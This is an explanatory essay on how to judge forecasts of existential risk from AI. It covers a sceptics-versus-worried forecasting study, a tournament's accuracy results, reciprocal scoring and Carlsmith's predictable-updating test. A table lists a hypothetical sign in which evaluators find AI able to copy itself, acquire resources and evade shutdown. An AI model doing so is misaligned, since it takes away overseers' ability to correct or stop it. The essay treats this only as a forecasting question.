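The institute also tried to find signs that would settle a disagreement. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. They read, argued online, and met in pairs on video calls, where they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", early events that would change their minds.

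The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI rather than to anything the sceptics had said. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

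The table gives each group's median forecasts for four of the signs. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they may not average correctly.

| Sign, by 2030 | Worried: chance of the sign | Worried: risk with it / without it | Sceptics: chance of the sign | Sceptics: risk with it / without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
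| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |

The question about evaluators was one of the best for bringing the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that its answer will narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The sceptics couldn't have expected to move much on any question. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising that to 1%, because a 10% chance of being at 1% accounts for the full 0.1%.

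Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Such a question is easy to resolve, but if the safety researchers are themselves taking cues from their colleagues, a change in their estimates may provide little new information about AI.

These numbers have two weaknesses for a judge using them in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the risk without the sign from participants' other answers instead of asking for it, so nobody can tell whether participants would have given numbers that averaged correctly. The answers also depended on how long people thought. When the worried group spent ten minutes on a nearly identical version of the question about evaluators, its median risk was 20% with the sign and 12% without it. After about an hour's work, the medians were 25% and 22.8%, so most of the difference had gone.

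Forecasters may also interpret a question's wording differently. A sceptic may expect an AI that "evades shutdown" to do so only in a harmless, technical sense, while a worried participant imagines it resisting a government. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether copies that restart one another would count, or whether the AI would have to break into secured computing clusters. If the milder version happens, a sceptic who barely changes her forecast may be updating as she said she would.

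A conditional forecast also doesn't show causation. A forecaster may assign a higher risk if the United States regulates AI because she thinks only alarming events would lead to regulation, even if she expects the rules to reduce the risk. This isn't a problem for grading her revision, since she will also learn about the alarming events.

### Whether accuracy on earlier questions carries over

Another approach is to trust the risk estimates of people who do well on questions that resolve soon. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022, asked the same people for both risk estimates and forecasts that would resolve soon. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, but neither group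 persuaded the other much. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

This tournament's 172 questions included the 38 mentioned earlier, which had resolved by mid-2025 and on which the two groups did about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

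| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the four ratios would give the experts a lead of 6 bits, or 64 to 1. That is far too much, because the same improvement in language models contributed to all four results. Treating them as one question with the average lead gives 1.5 bits, or about 3 to 1. These are also questions on which forecasters who expected rapid change did better. On green technology, where progress was slow, the experts did worse. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters had expected $4.50,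 but it cost $7.50.

The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. This is weak evidence that good forecasters are neither more sceptical nor more worried about these risks than others, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If skill accounts for only a quarter of the variance in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.1, and 169 people are too few to distinguish that from zero.

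The questions may also have tested the wrong skill. Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Over those three years, expecting little to happen was a good strategy. Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the worried is about whether it is also a good strategy for the rest of the century.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would put the experts 3.2 bits ahead, and a "no" would put the superforecasters 0.12 bits ahead. But a superforecaster who had always thought AGI would be safe could lose the 3.2 bits and still have no reason to raise her estimate of the risk. As with the survey experts who put AGI at 2050, the judge needs to have asked beforehand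 how AGI's arrival would affect that estimate.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that scores forecasts within days, however distant the event. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and splits them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person's score depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

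To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. Some could win prizes for forecasting the outcomes accurately, some for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the rest at random. The median standardised error, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the random group. Rewarding closeness to the panel thus worked about as well as rewarding accuracy, and both worked better than random prizes. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the panel group did slightly worse than the outcome group (−0.51 against −0.61).

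This is an encouraging result, but the superforecasters who took the survey were competing for prizes based on the outcomes, so the people predicting their answers had a target tied to what actually happened. With forecasts of extinction, neither group would have incentives tied to the outcome.

A second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters each estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies against COVID-19 would save, and the organisers scored each person against the other team. The teams' rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83, which Karger and colleagues take as a sign that the method produces stable answers. But two teams can also agree closely because they share an error. The forecasters also predicted total deaths, which the researchers could check. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000,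 and the United States had reported almost 317,000 by the end of that September.

Karger and colleagues describe how this could happen even without an honest mistake. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they all give the same forecast of pandemic deaths over the next century. They can all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree on any of these answers, none of them gains by being the only one to change. Karger and colleagues show that the answer from serious modelling is the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one person always works hard and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same number.

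The second condition is reasonable for oil prices but fails for AI risk, where 22 people worked hard for two months and still ended up at 0.12% and 20%. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster does best by reporting the median she expects from the other group. Someone who believes the risk is 10% should report about 0.4% if she faces the tournament's superforecasters and 3% if she faces its AI experts. The choice of panel therefore largely determines the answer, and a forecaster who has noticed something that others have missed scores worse if her report reflects it.

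Large teams that share information reduce this last problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Sharing information helps with facts that people can look up, but not with an argument that most of the panel has read and rejected. In the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who answered a follow-up survey admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they estimated the average difference at only 15%.

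The method may be more useful for rating how informative a question is and how insightful an explanation is, two further uses that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They treat the method as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores.

### When people expect to become more worried

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, offers a test that doesn't require an outcome or a panel. He asks how worried people will feel once they can see advanced machine intelligence up close, and says they should worry accordingly now. He noticed that after releases such as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, people try the new system, find it better than the last one, and become much more worried about AI risk. He accepts that this makes sense for someone who hadn't expected AI to improve so soon, or who has received other surprising evidence,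 such as experts quitting their jobs. Someone who already expects the next system to be impressive has less reason to wait until she sees it before becoming more worried.

Suppose Priya gives a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe. She also thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will be far more capable by 2030, in which case she would raise her forecast to 15%. Even if she would lower it to zero otherwise, the average forecast she should expect to hold in 2030 is 10.5%, which is inconsistent with her current 5%.

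Carlsmith advises raising the 5%, but the inconsistency doesn't show which number is wrong. Priya may be underestimating the risk now, or she may be predicting that a vivid demonstration will frighten her more than it should. The second explanation is a serious possibility because tournament forecasters tend to update too much. She can find out more by imagining the 2030 system in detail and asking what she would learn from it that she doesn't already expect. If she would learn nothing new, her estimate should be the same today as in 2030, whether or not 15% is the right number.

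A forecaster can expect to become somewhat more worried without making a mistake. Priya could consistently give herself an 80% chance of rising to 6% and a 20% chance of falling to 1%, since these average to her current 5%. But she can't consistently expect a large rise, because by the same arithmetic that limited the sceptics, her chance of later holding a probability at least twice as high as today's can't exceed one half.

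This limit applies to a person's forecasts of her own probability. When the worried group gave a 30% chance that the median superforecaster would reach 5% by 2030, it was predicting that other people would correct a mistake, which is consistent. A superforecaster at the tournament's median of 0.38% can't consistently give herself the same 30% chance, because the limit for her is 7.6%. The sceptics' median answer of 5% is within the limit, but it accounts for at least 0.25 of the 0.38 percentage points. Anyone at 0.38% who gives herself a 5% chance of reaching 5% or higher should expect to be at about 0.14% or lower, on average, if she doesn't reach it.

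A foreseen rise in public concern is weaker evidence that anyone made an error. Many of the people who became worried after GPT-4 may never have had a probability to revise. Fear can also grow because a danger is closer, even if its probability stays the same. To apply Carlsmith's test, a judge needs one person's stated probability for a fixed event and the probabilities that person expects to state later. If the median superforecaster's estimate does reach 5% in 2030, the rise alone won't prove that 0.38% was wrong in 2022, because a sound forecast of 0.38% has at most about a one-in-thirteen chance of rising to 5%.
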